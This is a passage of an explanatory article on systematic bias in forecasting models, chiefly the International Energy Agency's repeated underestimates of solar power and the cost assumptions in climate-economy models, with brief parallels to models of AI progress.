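# Systematic bias in quantitative models of AI progress and economic impact

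## What makes a forecasting model biased and not merely wrong?

A forecasting model is systematically biased if it tends to miss in the same direction rather than scatter around the truth. Quantitative models of AI progress use measurable inputs, such as the amount of computation used to train a system, to estimate dates or growth rates. Some estimate when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. Others estimate how much AI's capabilities will add to productivity. A few attempt both, such as GATE, in which the research group Epoch AI combined a model of AI development with a model of the whole economy.

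Most of these models date from the 2020s, and many of the years they cover are still in the future, but energy forecasting has a longer record. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, writing in pv magazine in 2025, compared the 1993 to 2022 editions with what happened. Projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those of solar power were mostly too low, sometimes by a lot. The 2010 edition implied about 85 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2017, and the German broadcaster DW put the shortfall at 315 gigawatts.

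The IEA could see each miss before it published the next edition, yet it kept making the same error. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted successive editions on one chart, and Koomey describes the pattern in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Every year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly constant, so each edition showed exponential growth ending at about its publication date.

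The same thing could happen with AI. Models of AI also forecast quantities that multiply from year to year, and they rest on a few parameters estimated at one date that may have changed since. Their forecasts can also be too high. A model that extends a fast trend beyond the point where it slows will overestimate, and can keep doing so for years.

### Error, bias and scatter

A forecast error is the predicted value minus the observed value, so it is negative when the forecast was too low. Bias is what remains after averaging the errors of many forecasts. Scatter is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose the true value is 100 every time, and two forecasters make five attempts each:

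| | Forecasts | Errors, counted in doublings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50, 200, 50, 200, 50 | −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | −0.2 |
| Forecaster B | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

All ten forecasts are off by a factor of two, so a score that counts only the size of the misses rates A and B equally. But A's errors go in both directions and nearly cancel, averaging −0.2 only because five is an odd number. B's forecasts are all too low, so their errors don't cancel at all. Anyone who notices this pattern can correct B's next forecast by doubling it, but no correction that simple works for A.

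The table counts errors in logarithms, and the reason shows up if one uses plain subtraction instead. A's errors are then −50, +100, −50, +100 and −50, which average +10. By that measure A tends to overestimate, although three of A's five forecasts were too low. Percentages have the same fault. Morley, Brito and Welling, in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (2018), give the case of a prediction of 1,000 where the outcome is 500, which counts as a 100% error, while a prediction of 500 where the outcome is 1,000 counts as only 50%. Their remedy is the log error:

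log error = log(predicted ÷ observed)

The log error is zero for a perfect forecast, and it has the same size for an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor. One unit of error is a factor of two with base-2 logarithms and a factor of ten with base-10 logarithms, so a miss by a factor of two is about 0.3 in base 10.

Log errors also suit quantities that grow by multiples. If a forecaster assumes growth of 10% a year and the true rate is 30%, the log error widens by the same amount every year, so a single wrong growth rate appears as a straight line. Measured in gigawatts or dollars, the error grows faster each year, and the last year or two account for most of the total.

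The choice of average is a smaller matter. Morley and colleagues take the median of the log errors so that one extreme value cannot determine the result. But the median can mislead when there are only five forecasts, as it does here, where A and B both have a median of −1.

Five misses in the same direction do not prove bias. If each miss were an independent coin toss, all five would be low one time in 32, but forecasts that an organisation reissues every year are far from independent. If five vintages (dated editions of the same forecast) all predict the year 2009, a financial crash in 2008 throws them all off in the same direction, so the five misses reflect a single piece of bad luck. Luck is a poor explanation for the IEA's low solar forecasts because the later vintages started from the new, higher figures and then missed low again. OTexts' *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a set of slides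 for a standard forecasting textbook, gives two checks for errors one step ahead. The errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with one another. If they are correlated, the past errors hold information that the forecaster failed to use.

There are two ways to collect forecast errors. A retrospective audit compares published forecasts with what happened later. A hindcast tests a forecasting method by giving it only the data up to some past year, having it predict the years after, and scoring the result. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) ran hindcasts on cost data for 62 technologies and scored them by log error. One formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, fitted the past well but predicted so erratically that it was dropped from the comparison. A check of fit alone would not have revealed this problem. A hindcast is still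 a weaker test than an audit, because whoever chooses the methods to try already knows roughly what happened.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what its maker expects to happen. A projection is the result of a calculation from assumptions that its maker need not expect to hold. A scenario is a projection with its conditions spelled out, such as "governments adopt no new policies". The term came from researchers at the RAND Corporation in the 1960s. Herman Kahn, one of those researchers, later explained that they chose the word to make the idea sound less grand (Pielke 2025, *Hits and Misses*).

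The solar numbers in the *World Energy Outlook* come from scenarios. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), which documents the model behind them, states that no single scenario "should be regarded as a forecast". In the 2026 edition, the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies firmly in place in August 2026 and lets time-limited measures lapse. The Stated Policies Scenario adds concrete proposals and assumes that governments renew expiring measures. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario starts from its goal and works out a path to it.

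Scenarios are harder to score because either the assumptions or the model can be wrong. Suppose a scenario assumes no new policies, and solar then grows twice as fast as projected. The model is at fault if governments introduced no new policies, but if they did, the miss may not be evidence about the model. Governments usually introduce some, so the clean test is to rerun the old model with the actual policies and see how much of the gap remains, though few outsiders can do this.

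The defence that "it was only a scenario" is weaker than it sounds. Holding policy constant does not by itself imply flat solar sales. Koomey asks why growth would stop if policy had driven it and that policy remained in place. Scenarios that start from a goal assume strong climate policy, but Pielke points out that solar installations have far exceeded those too, while nuclear power has fallen short of them. It is therefore hard to attribute the solar gap to governments doing more than those scenarios assumed.

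The IEA also publishes figures that it calls forecasts, and the defence does not apply to those. The forecasts in its *Renewable electricity* (2026) extend to 2031, and Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports the solar total for 2026 to 2031 as about 3,600 gigawatts. These forecasts have changed a lot between editions. The agency's 2022 forecast of renewables growth was 76% higher than its forecast from two years earlier, according to Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. Some of the increase came from new policy, which the agency said it had taken into account, so the revision does not by itself measure bias.

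### Wright's law

Much of the argument about solar comes down to how modellers treat falling costs. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacture, proposed that the cost of making a thing falls as a power of the total number made so far:

C = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, C is the unit cost at that point, C₀ and x₀ are the starting values of C and x, and w sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling cumulative production from x₀ makes x/x₀ equal to 2, which multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−w).

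With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of production reduces cost to 80% of its previous level, and w is about 0.32. After five doublings, production is 32 times its starting level and cost is about 33% of its starting level (0.8⁵). Koomey puts the historical learning rate for solar panels at 20 to 25%.

The main rival to Wright's law is the generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production. Wright's law was slightly more accurate in the hindcasts by Nagy and colleagues. The two are hard to separate because production of most technologies has grown exponentially, and both formulas then give the same curve. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a 20% learning rate (a 20% fall in cost per doubling) means cost falls by about 7% a year. The formulas give different forecasts when production growth speeds up or slows down.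 If the doubling time lengthens to six years, Wright's law predicts that cost will be 57% of its starting level after fifteen years, while the generalised Moore's law still predicts 33%.

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. To predict what a solar panel will cost in 2035, a forecaster must first estimate how many panels the world will have made by then, and any bias in that estimate will also bias the predicted cost.

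### Effective compute and total factor productivity

Effective compute is one of two quantities that play roughly the same role in AI models as capacity and cost do in solar ones. It is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some base year. Suppose a developer uses ten times as many arithmetic operations for training as it did two years ago, and better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 10 × 3 × 3, or 90. The measure puts more computation and better methods on one scale, but only the amount of computation can be counted directly. Algorithmic progress, the yearly factor from better methods, has to be estimated from how much computation an older method would have needed to do equally well, and the estimate can depend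 on the task and the size of the model.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists often write output as Y = A K^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is TFP. They can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as what is left after subtracting the contribution of the inputs. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital's share is one third, then capital accounts for 1 percentage point and labour for about 0.7, which leaves TFP growth of about 1.3%. AI raises TFP when it lets the same people and equipment produce more. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes errors in measuring output or capital.

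### Five places where bias enters

1. A badly chosen parameter gives an error that compounds. If a modeller sets algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year and the truth is four, effective compute comes out too low by a third more each year, and after ten years by a factor of almost 18. Often the number was right once. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* (2017), which presents a model of the economy, energy and climate, reports that replacing cost data from 2008 with data from 2014 changed the model's results substantially, because solar and wind had become so much cheaper in between.

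2. A wrong functional form fits the past and bends the wrong way afterwards. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind power into parts. Solar modules and the rest of a solar installation have both become cheaper by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become cheaper by about 4% a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen at all. They therefore expect wind to approach a floor cost, a minimum below which the cost does not go, of about $35 per megawatt-hour, and see no such floor ahead for solar. A modeller who draws a plain exponential for wind will end up too low, and one who gives solar a floor like wind's will end up too high, however carefully either of them fits the curve.

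3. A missing feedback leaves out an effect of the outcome on its own causes. Take the flat line in the solar scenarios at face value: 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years, on top of the roughly 400 that existed in 2017. Cumulative capacity grows sixfold, which is 2.6 doublings, and at a 20% learning rate panels become 44% cheaper. Buyers would presumably respond by installing more of them, and the line would not stay flat. A model that takes costs as given cannot produce that response. As of 2017, according to *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy*, only some energy models generated learning curves internally. The corresponding loop in AI runs through research, where better systems help to build the next ones.

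4. An imposed limit holds a result down by decree. Some of the energy models in the same comparison capped solar and wind at a fixed share of electricity, such as 30%, to stand in for the difficulty of running a grid on them. Koomey recalls finding three layers of such limits in the US government's main energy model, which kept wind power out even under high carbon taxes. He suspects something similar in the IEA's model, though he finds it strange that a limit meant for high shares of solar should bind from the first year.

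5. A scenario read as a forecast puts the bias in the reading. The IEA describes its Current Policies Scenario as generally cautious about new technology, and says that it tends to show slower adoption than recent years have seen. A finance ministry that plans around it as the expected future takes on that caution without having decided to. The same goes for a growth model in which AI automates a tenth of all tasks because the modeller typed in a tenth: the result may follow correctly from the assumption, and it is no evidence that the share will stop there.

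## How far did the International Energy Agency underestimate solar power?

Many forecasters outside the IEA build on the *World Energy Outlook*, so its errors spread to their forecasts. *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (pv magazine USA, 2020) disputes the agency's description of the Outlook as "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) says that researchers often calibrate the scenarios used by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, to the IEA's. Policymakers also rely on the Outlook, and some try to shape it. The United States supplies 14% of the agency's budget. *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025) reports that the IEA revived one of its scenarios in 2025 after heavy pressure from the Trump administration.

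The IEA's scenarios have changed names over the years, which complicates comparisons between editions. The middle scenario, which most critics assess, was the New Policies Scenario until 2018 and became the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019. The more ambitious scenario, built around climate goals, was the Sustainable Development Scenario in the late 2010s and has been the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario since 2021. The agency dropped the least ambitious one, the Current Policies Scenario, in 2020, saying that such a future was "difficult to imagine", and brought it back in 2025.

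### The audits

Installed capacity is the total that exists at a given date, while annual additions are what the world builds in one year. If additions stay at 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years, capacity still climbs by 2,000 gigawatts, so a chart of capacity looks like healthy growth even though a chart of additions is flat.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) describes a version of Hoekstra's chart that compares projected solar additions with actual ones, using the IEA's Outlooks from 13 of the previous 16 years. Hoekstra wrote that every time since 2002, the IEA had assumed that the sector would hardly grow or would even contract.

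In the 2010 edition, the agency projected additions of less than 10 gigawatts a year. The actual figure for 2017 was 98.9 gigawatts, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). In early 2016, the IEA expected additions of 50 gigawatts a year, followed by a levelling-off and a decline, as ScienceAlert reported. When the 2018 edition came out, the world was adding about 100 gigawatts a year, and the agency's New Policies Scenario projected a slow fall to 90 by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, by the IEA's own count in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026). The starting level of the projections rose about tenfold between the 2010 and 2018 editions, but the agency kept projecting that annual additions would stay nearly flat or fall.

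A flat forecast was an especially poor choice for this industry. The IEA notes in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) that 2024 was the 23rd consecutive year in which renewables set a deployment record. When deployment rises almost every year, a flat forecast will be too low almost immediately. pv magazine USA points out that in most editions the solar error appeared in the first projected year, which makes it hard to blame unforeseeable events.

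Hoekstra's chart follows one scenario per edition, so it can't show whether the choice of scenario matters. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* partly addresses this with a colleague's plot of solar installations in all three scenarios of the 2017 and 2018 editions. In the 2017 edition, annual installations by 2040 were nearly twice as high under New Policies as under Current Policies, although the two scenarios differ mainly in whether governments renew measures that expire. In the 2018 edition, they were about 50% higher. In both editions, installations under Sustainable Development were roughly double those under New Policies. Koomey concludes that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, perhaps the only one.

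The widest audit covers all the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, including both the business-as-usual scenarios and those that start from a goal. Researchers at LUT University in Finland published it in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* in 2025, and Lopez, Keiner and Breyer summarised it in pv magazine. It found that the Outlooks projected total energy demand well and solar badly. The same agency made both sets of projections with the same view of the world economy, and the same recessions and booms affected them, so general bad luck should have made the demand projections inaccurate too. A more likely reason is that demand changes by a few percent a year, so assuming that next year will resemble this one causes little error. The same assumption causes large errors for solar, because its capacity was doubling every two or three years.

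The summary also compares the IEA's scenarios with earlier work from LUT University, in which the world eventually has 63.4 terawatts (63,400 gigawatts) of solar, about four times as much as in the most optimistic Outlook in the audit. This compares one model with another, so it is not evidence of error. The LUT group advocates a fully renewable energy system, and its long-range numbers are still untested.

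A renewable energy sub-programme within the IEA, backed by eight member countries, reviewed the 2013 World Energy Outlook and earlier editions. It judged the scenarios to be generally of high quality but found that they underestimated renewables, according to CleanTechnica's *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables* (2014).

The table shows three editions for which both projected and later observed capacity are available. The 2015 figures come from *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). The last row combines the stated-policies figure from PV Tech's *Solar and wind to dominate new installs* with the end-of-2025 total from PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

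| Edition | Projected installed capacity | Actual installed capacity | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 85 GW in 2017 | 402 GW in 2017 | too low by a factor of 4.7 |
| 2015, New Policies | 1,405 GW in 2050 | 1,610 GW in 2023 | level passed at least 27 years early |
| 2021, Stated Policies | 2,550 GW in 2030 | about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025 | level passed about five years early |

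Only the first row compares a projection with the outcome for the same year, and its log error is −2.2 doublings after seven years. Evans and Viisainen report that capacity in 2023 was 40 times its 2010 level, which puts 2010 at about 40 gigawatts. Growing from 40 to 85 gigawatts in seven years would have taken 11% a year, but capacity grew by 39% a year.

Creutzig finds much the same gap for an earlier period. The IEA's projections for 1998 to 2010 had solar growing by 16 to 32% a year, but actual growth averaged 38%. Because growth compounds, capacity reaches 5.7 times its starting level after a decade at 19% a year and 25 times at 38%, so a ten-year projection that assumed the lower rate would be too low by a factor of more than four.

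### Why the line stayed flat

Outsiders cannot run the IEA's model, so most explanations for the flat line are informed guesses. 24/7 Wall St. lists several from Hoekstra. One is lack of imagination, since established industries rarely foresee technologies that grow exponentially. Another is that modellers refine a model over many years until it is hard to adapt, particularly if it assumes an economy near equilibrium.

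The evidence about costs is firmer. In the 2004 edition, the IEA assumed that the capital cost of solar in 2030 would be around ten times what it actually was in 2016. A model that selects the cheapest source of electricity will include little solar at that price. Hoekstra accepts that the cost assumptions were too high but doubts that this is a sufficient explanation, since it leaves open why the IEA underestimated how far prices would fall. The two errors probably reinforced each other, because costs fall less when solar grows slowly, and higher costs in turn limit growth.

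The IEA's assumptions about borrowing costs also mattered. Solar plants use no fuel but are expensive to build, so the price of their electricity depends heavily on interest rates. In 2020 the IEA made a major update to its assumptions about financing costs for wind and solar, and its projections rose significantly, according to *'Exceptional new normal'* (Evans, 2021). This is useful evidence because changing an input to the model moved the solar projection without any new government policy.

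Storage is a less convincing explanation. People close to the modellers told Hoekstra that solar "explodes" in the model when they leave out storage costs. He replies that storage is a minor problem while solar supplies less than about a fifth of electricity, and that the projections went flat long before that. The LUT group also criticises how the later editions treat storage. As far as it could tell, the model includes only large batteries owned by utilities and leaves out those in homes and electric cars, which could also absorb solar power at midday.

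Some critics suspect political motives. Claudia Kemfert of the German Institute for Economic Research told DW that the fossil-fuel and nuclear industries have an interest in exaggerating the cost of renewables. Hoekstra also considers whether the old energy industry shaped the agency's thinking, and guesses that any such influence was largely unconscious. Greenpeace's record weakens the political explanation. Creutzig found that the scenarios Greenpeace published between 2007 and 2010 were the most optimistic he examined but still too low, because they projected that growth would slow to 24 to 32% a year, and it stayed higher. Since Greenpeace supports solar and underestimated it too, it seems more likely that both organizations found it hard to believe such fast growth would last. The IEA missed by more, though, and politics may account for some of the difference.

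Creutzig adds that energy models in general represented policy crudely, often as a single carbon price, and left out buyers who would pay extra for panels on their own roofs. Many also assumed solar costs would fall too slowly, as the next section describes.

### Did policy make the difference?

The IEA says its critics have misunderstood the Outlook. Jon Custer, a spokesperson, told DW that it contains scenarios based on actual government policies, not forecasts. Governments then did more than the scenarios assumed, and solar grew faster than the scenarios showed.

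Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity and California's renewable quotas made solar grow faster than modellers had expected, as Creutzig says. The 2015 Outlook came out shortly before the Paris Agreement, in which nearly every country promised to limit its emissions, so new policy presumably explains part of that edition's underestimate.

It is harder to see how new policy could explain an error that recurred every year. Hoekstra told pv magazine USA that for this defence to work, governments would have had to add large unplanned subsidies each year, but they did not always do so and sometimes withdrew subsidies. In its May 2021 renewables update, the IEA raised its forecast for China because more wind and solar projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies.

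Koomey goes further, objecting that keeping the same policies should keep much of the growth too. Critics had argued this about the IEA's solar projections for years, and the agency now says something close to it. When it brought back the Current Policies Scenario, it warned readers not to treat the scenario as "business as usual". For technologies that are already spreading, the agency wrote in an article that Evans and Nam quote, business as usual would mean "continuing the current process of change and, in some cases, accelerating it".

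If weak policy assumptions fully explained the underestimates, the agency's more ambitious scenarios should have come out about right or too high. In the 2018 edition, Koomey found roughly twice as many installations by 2040 in the Sustainable Development Scenario as in New Policies, which stayed around 100 gigawatts a year. That implies something like 200 gigawatts a year, and the world built three times that in 2025. The Net Zero scenario of 2022 comes closer, with additions peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040, but additions in 2025 were already within a tenth of that peak even though the world was not on a path to net zero.

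The IEA's own revisions also suggest that it underestimated solar. The highest solar capacity in any Outlook scenario up to 2022 was 15.5 terawatts, which that year's Net Zero scenario reached in 2050. In 2024, the agency projected more than 16 terawatts in 2050 in its Stated Policies Scenario. Evans and Viisainen put this 30% above the previous edition's figure. Governments had passed new laws in the meantime, but they had not adopted a programme to eliminate emissions by 2050, so most of the change must have come from how the agency thought solar would respond to a given set of policies.

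The IEA also underestimated battery storage. In 2022 it expected 1,296 gigawatts by 2050, but by 2024 it expected 1,630 gigawatts as early as 2030. Koomey had written earlier that he would be very surprised if storage did not have the same problem as solar.

For a time, the publications that the IEA does call forecasts were also too low. In May 2021 the agency raised its forecast of that year's wind and solar growth by more than 25% from its November 2020 figure. The new number exceeded even November's "accelerated case", according to Evans. It was also nearly 40% above the May 2020 forecast, though that comparison is a little unfair because the IEA had then reasonably expected the Covid-19 pandemic to hit construction badly. The damage turned out to be largely confined to the first months of 2020.

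Without rerunning the old editions under the policies that governments actually adopted, nobody outside the agency can say exactly how much of the underestimate came from policy and how much from the model. But the ambitious scenarios put a limit on how much policy can explain, and that leaves a large part of the underestimate unexplained by policy.

### The opposite error for nuclear power

In the 2010 edition, the IEA projected 470 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017. DW gives the actual figure as 353, so the projection was a third too high. This is an error of +0.4 doublings, compared with −2.2 for solar in the same edition and for the same year. DW also cites a 2015 study that found the same imbalance between nuclear and renewables in later editions.

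Bad luck played a larger role here. The Fukushima accident, which no energy model could have predicted, happened in March 2011, a few months after the IEA published that edition. Japan shut down its reactors, and Germany immediately closed several of its own and hurried to retire the rest. But nuclear construction was slow almost everywhere, with only 2.7 gigawatts of new reactors starting up in 2017, and Kemfert says the IEA ignored rising nuclear costs. Sven Teske, a researcher in Sydney, told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated", but DW offers nothing to confirm this.

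The nuclear error is proportionally much smaller than the solar one. The solar error is also larger in gigawatts, but each gigawatt of nuclear capacity generates more electricity because reactors run more of the time. The 2022 Net Zero scenario has 15.5 terawatts of solar panels generating about 27,000 terawatt-hours a year, which is 20% of what they would produce at full output around the clock. If reactors manage 80%, the nuclear error is larger in terawatt-hours, because the 117 gigawatts of missing nuclear capacity would have generated about 820 terawatt-hours a year and the 317 gigawatts of unexpected solar about 555.

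The two errors may also be connected. An energy model has to meet a given demand from a mix of sources, so every terawatt-hour it assigns to a reactor is one that solar doesn't have to supply. The total can therefore be right when the parts are wrong, and an accurate projection of energy demand is little evidence that the projections for individual technologies are accurate.

### The 2024 to 2026 editions

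The IEA now forecasts far more solar power than it used to, but it still expects annual additions to barely grow. In the Current Policies Scenario of its 2025 Outlook, additions stall at about the 2024 level and average 540 gigawatts a year to 2035, according to pv magazine, largely because grids have trouble absorbing more solar power. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives a range of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year across the two policy scenarios. Additions in 2025 were 605 gigawatts, 12% more than the year before, so they would have to fall to match the lower scenario, or grow slightly and then level off to match the higher one.

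The 2026 Outlook, published in November, does not seem to change this picture. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the Hormuz crisis and the energy shock it caused.

The agency's shorter-term forecasts also show annual additions staying roughly flat. In 2025, pv magazine reported that the agency expected about 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2025 and 2030, with additions slowing slightly from 2026 to 2028. A year later, it expected 3.6 terawatts between 2026 and 2031, according to Touriño Jacobo. Both forecasts average about 600 gigawatts a year, close to what the world installed in 2025. If additions kept growing by 12% a year, the total for 2026 to 2031 would be about 5.5 terawatts.

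It is too early to say that the flat forecast repeats the IEA's old error, though. The agency's near-term numbers are now close. Its 2025 forecast expected nearly 600 gigawatts of new solar that year and the total was 605, although most of the year had passed when the forecast came out. The IEA has also begun to revise some forecasts down. According to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*, the agency cut its 2025 forecast for US solar growth to 2030 by almost 40%, or about 140 gigawatts, and lowered its figure for renewables in China by 5% because of a new auction policy. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* projects that total renewable additions will fall in 2026 before surging again. If solar additions fall too, a flat forecast will be too high in its first year, instead of too low as before.

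Solar's growth rate has also fallen, which makes a forecast of constant annual additions less wrong than it used to be. Capacity grew by about 39% a year from 2010 to 2017 and by about 27% a year from 2017 to 2025. Extending the earlier rate from the end of 2017 would have given a forecast of 5,600 gigawatts for 2025, twice the actual figure. Assuming additions of 100 gigawatts a year, roughly as the IEA did, would have given 1,200, too low by a factor of 2.3. Over those eight years, the critics' exponential forecast was only slightly more accurate than the IEA's approach.

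## Why did climate-economy models miss the fall in solar costs?

Climate-economy models also projected too little solar power, and the reasons are easier to find because several of the teams that run them have published their inputs. These models, called integrated assessment models, combine a model of the economy with a model of the energy system, and often with one of the climate. The IPCC uses their results to describe how the world could keep warming below a given limit.

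Creutzig describes one comparison of climate-economy models that fed into the IPCC's work. In scenarios that kept warming below 2°C, solar supplies 8 to 35 exajoules of electricity a year in 2050, about 5 to 17% of the total, while biomass supplies 50 to 90 exajoules of energy. The world passed the bottom of the solar range about 25 years early. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that panels generate on average 10 to 25% of their maximum output. At 15%, the 2,800 gigawatts in place at the end of 2025 would generate about 13 exajoules a year. The world built them without the strict climate policy that those scenarios assumed.

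### How the models select technologies

Most integrated assessment models work out the cheapest way to run the whole energy system, as if one planner decided what everybody builds. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The modeller sets how much electricity, heat and fuel each region will need in each period, or derives it from economic growth.
2. The modeller gives every technology a cost and a rule for how that cost changes over time.
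3. The modeller adds limits on emissions, on how fast a technology can grow, and on how much electricity can come from sources that depend on the weather.
4. An algorithm searches for the mix of plants that meets demand at the lowest total cost without breaking any of the limits.

For solar, the cost in step 2 is mostly the cost of building the plant. Baumgärtner and Farmer use the standard formula:

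cost of electricity = (I × C + O) ÷ Y

Here I is the investment per kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of it that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly running cost and Y is the electricity that a kilowatt of capacity generates in a year. Suppose a plant costs $500 per kilowatt, investors recover 7% of that a year, yearly running costs are 1% of the investment, and the panels generate 15% of their maximum output, or 1,314 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt a year. The electricity then costs ($35 + $5) ÷ 1,314, or about $30 per megawatt-hour. If the plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, the electricity costs about $61 per megawatt-hour.

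If the only alternative costs $50 per megawatt-hour, the algorithm builds no solar at $61 and only solar at $30. With solar's share limited to 30%, it builds 30% solar at the lower price. Real models cover many regions and several kinds of demand, so the switch is less abrupt, but pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021) reports that different cost assumptions can still more than double the solar generation that a given model projects. One reason modellers add limits is that, without them, small changes in cost can make projected solar grow faster than any real industry could build it.

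### Learning rates and starting costs

In *Solar photovoltaics is ready to power a sustainable future*, Victoria, Haegel and colleagues (2021) asked why so many models projected only a minor role for solar. They found that solar modules had kept a learning rate of 23% since 1976, as pv magazine reports, while the models overestimated the cost of solar power.

A few percentage points in the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time capacity doubles, make a large difference over time. Solar capacity doubled just over six times between 2010 and 2025. Six doublings reduce a cost of 100 to 21 at a learning rate of 23%, but only to 53 at 10%. Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025), in *Are we too pessimistic?*, traced a gap between two projections for Europe to this kind of difference in assumed learning rates. One projection assumed 25% for modules, and the other assumed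 about 10% in the short term and 19 to 23% later.

The starting cost matters as much as the learning rate. A projection that starts at twice the true cost stays too high by a factor of two. At a 20% learning rate, that puts it about three doublings of cumulative capacity behind, or seven to eight years at the pace of 2010 to 2025. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues suspect that the highest European projection in their sample relied on costs from 2015. They also single out an IEA battery projection that applied a reasonable learning rate, 16%, to a 2015 cost that was too high.

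When a price falls for decades, old price data are nearly always too high, so slow updating alone is enough to produce a systematic bias. If prices went up and down instead, old data would cause only harmless scatter. Even a short delay can cause a large error, because the cost of solar modules and stationary batteries almost halved during 2023.

Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues compared 40 studies published since 2020, covering more than 150 scenarios. Large solar plants cost about $500 per kilowatt on average at the end of 2023. Nearly all the studies had assumed a higher cost for that year, although their figures mostly fell within the range of real projects. Average projections for 2050 ranged from $160 to $630 per kilowatt. They conclude that most 2050 projections are roughly similar to today's costs. An earlier study from the German Aerospace Center found that only one of the scenario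 studies it selected had solar electricity costing less in 2050 than the winning auction bids at the time of the study, according to pv magazine.

*Are we too pessimistic?* samples many kinds of energy study, so it is evidence about the inputs used across energy research more than about integrated assessment models in particular. Its assessment of projections for 2050 also depends partly on how costs change from here. A projection of $630 already looks too high, but one of $160 implies that costs will fall by another two thirds, and nobody knows yet whether that is pessimistic.

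### Floor costs

A floor cost stops the decline at a level the modeller chooses in advance. Suppose a technology costs 100 and has a learning rate of 20%, and the modeller sets a floor at 50. The modeller can either let the cost follow the normal curve until it reaches 50 or apply learning only to the part of the cost above 50.

| Doublings of production | No floor | Cost stops at 50 | Only the part above 50 falls |
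|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 82 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 76 |
| 4 | 41 | 50 | 70 |
| 5 | 33 | 50 | 66 |
| 6 | 26 | 50 | 63 |

The two columns are identical for the first three doublings, but after six, the cost with a hard floor is nearly twice what it would be without one. A modeller who checked the hard floor against the data after three doublings would find a perfect fit and no sign of the error that starts with the fourth.

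Marta Victoria told Aarhus University that in all the models behind the IPCC's reports, the cost of solar fell to a minimum of €1 per watt in 2050, but the average cost was already below this in 2021. LUT University, where one of her co-authors works, says that most of the models assumed more than $1,000 per kilowatt, which is about the same as €1 per watt. By the formula above, assuming $1,000 instead of today's $500 doubles the price of solar electricity, which can be enough for solar to lose the contest in step 4.

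*The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (Creutzig et al., 2017) ran REMIND, a global model from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, with observed solar capacity and costs and new estimates of learning. In the model, solar supplied 30% of the world's electricity in 2050 without subsidies under a pessimistic floor cost, and up to 50% under a more optimistic one. Even the pessimistic result is well above the 5 to 17% in the earlier comparison, but that comparison covered many models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the new inputs exactly. The results do show that a standard cost-minimising model can project a lot of solar power when its inputs are up to date.

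Some cost floors are justified, and wind power's probably is. Baumgärtner and Farmer see none ahead for solar, which they expect to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, or $12 to $15 if its growth slows, which they think is likely. Solar can't get cheaper forever, but a modeller needs a physical or economic reason to choose a particular floor. Henze (2023), in a thesis on how the most popular models treat technical change, called the floors "unfounded".

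### Caps on growth and on solar's share

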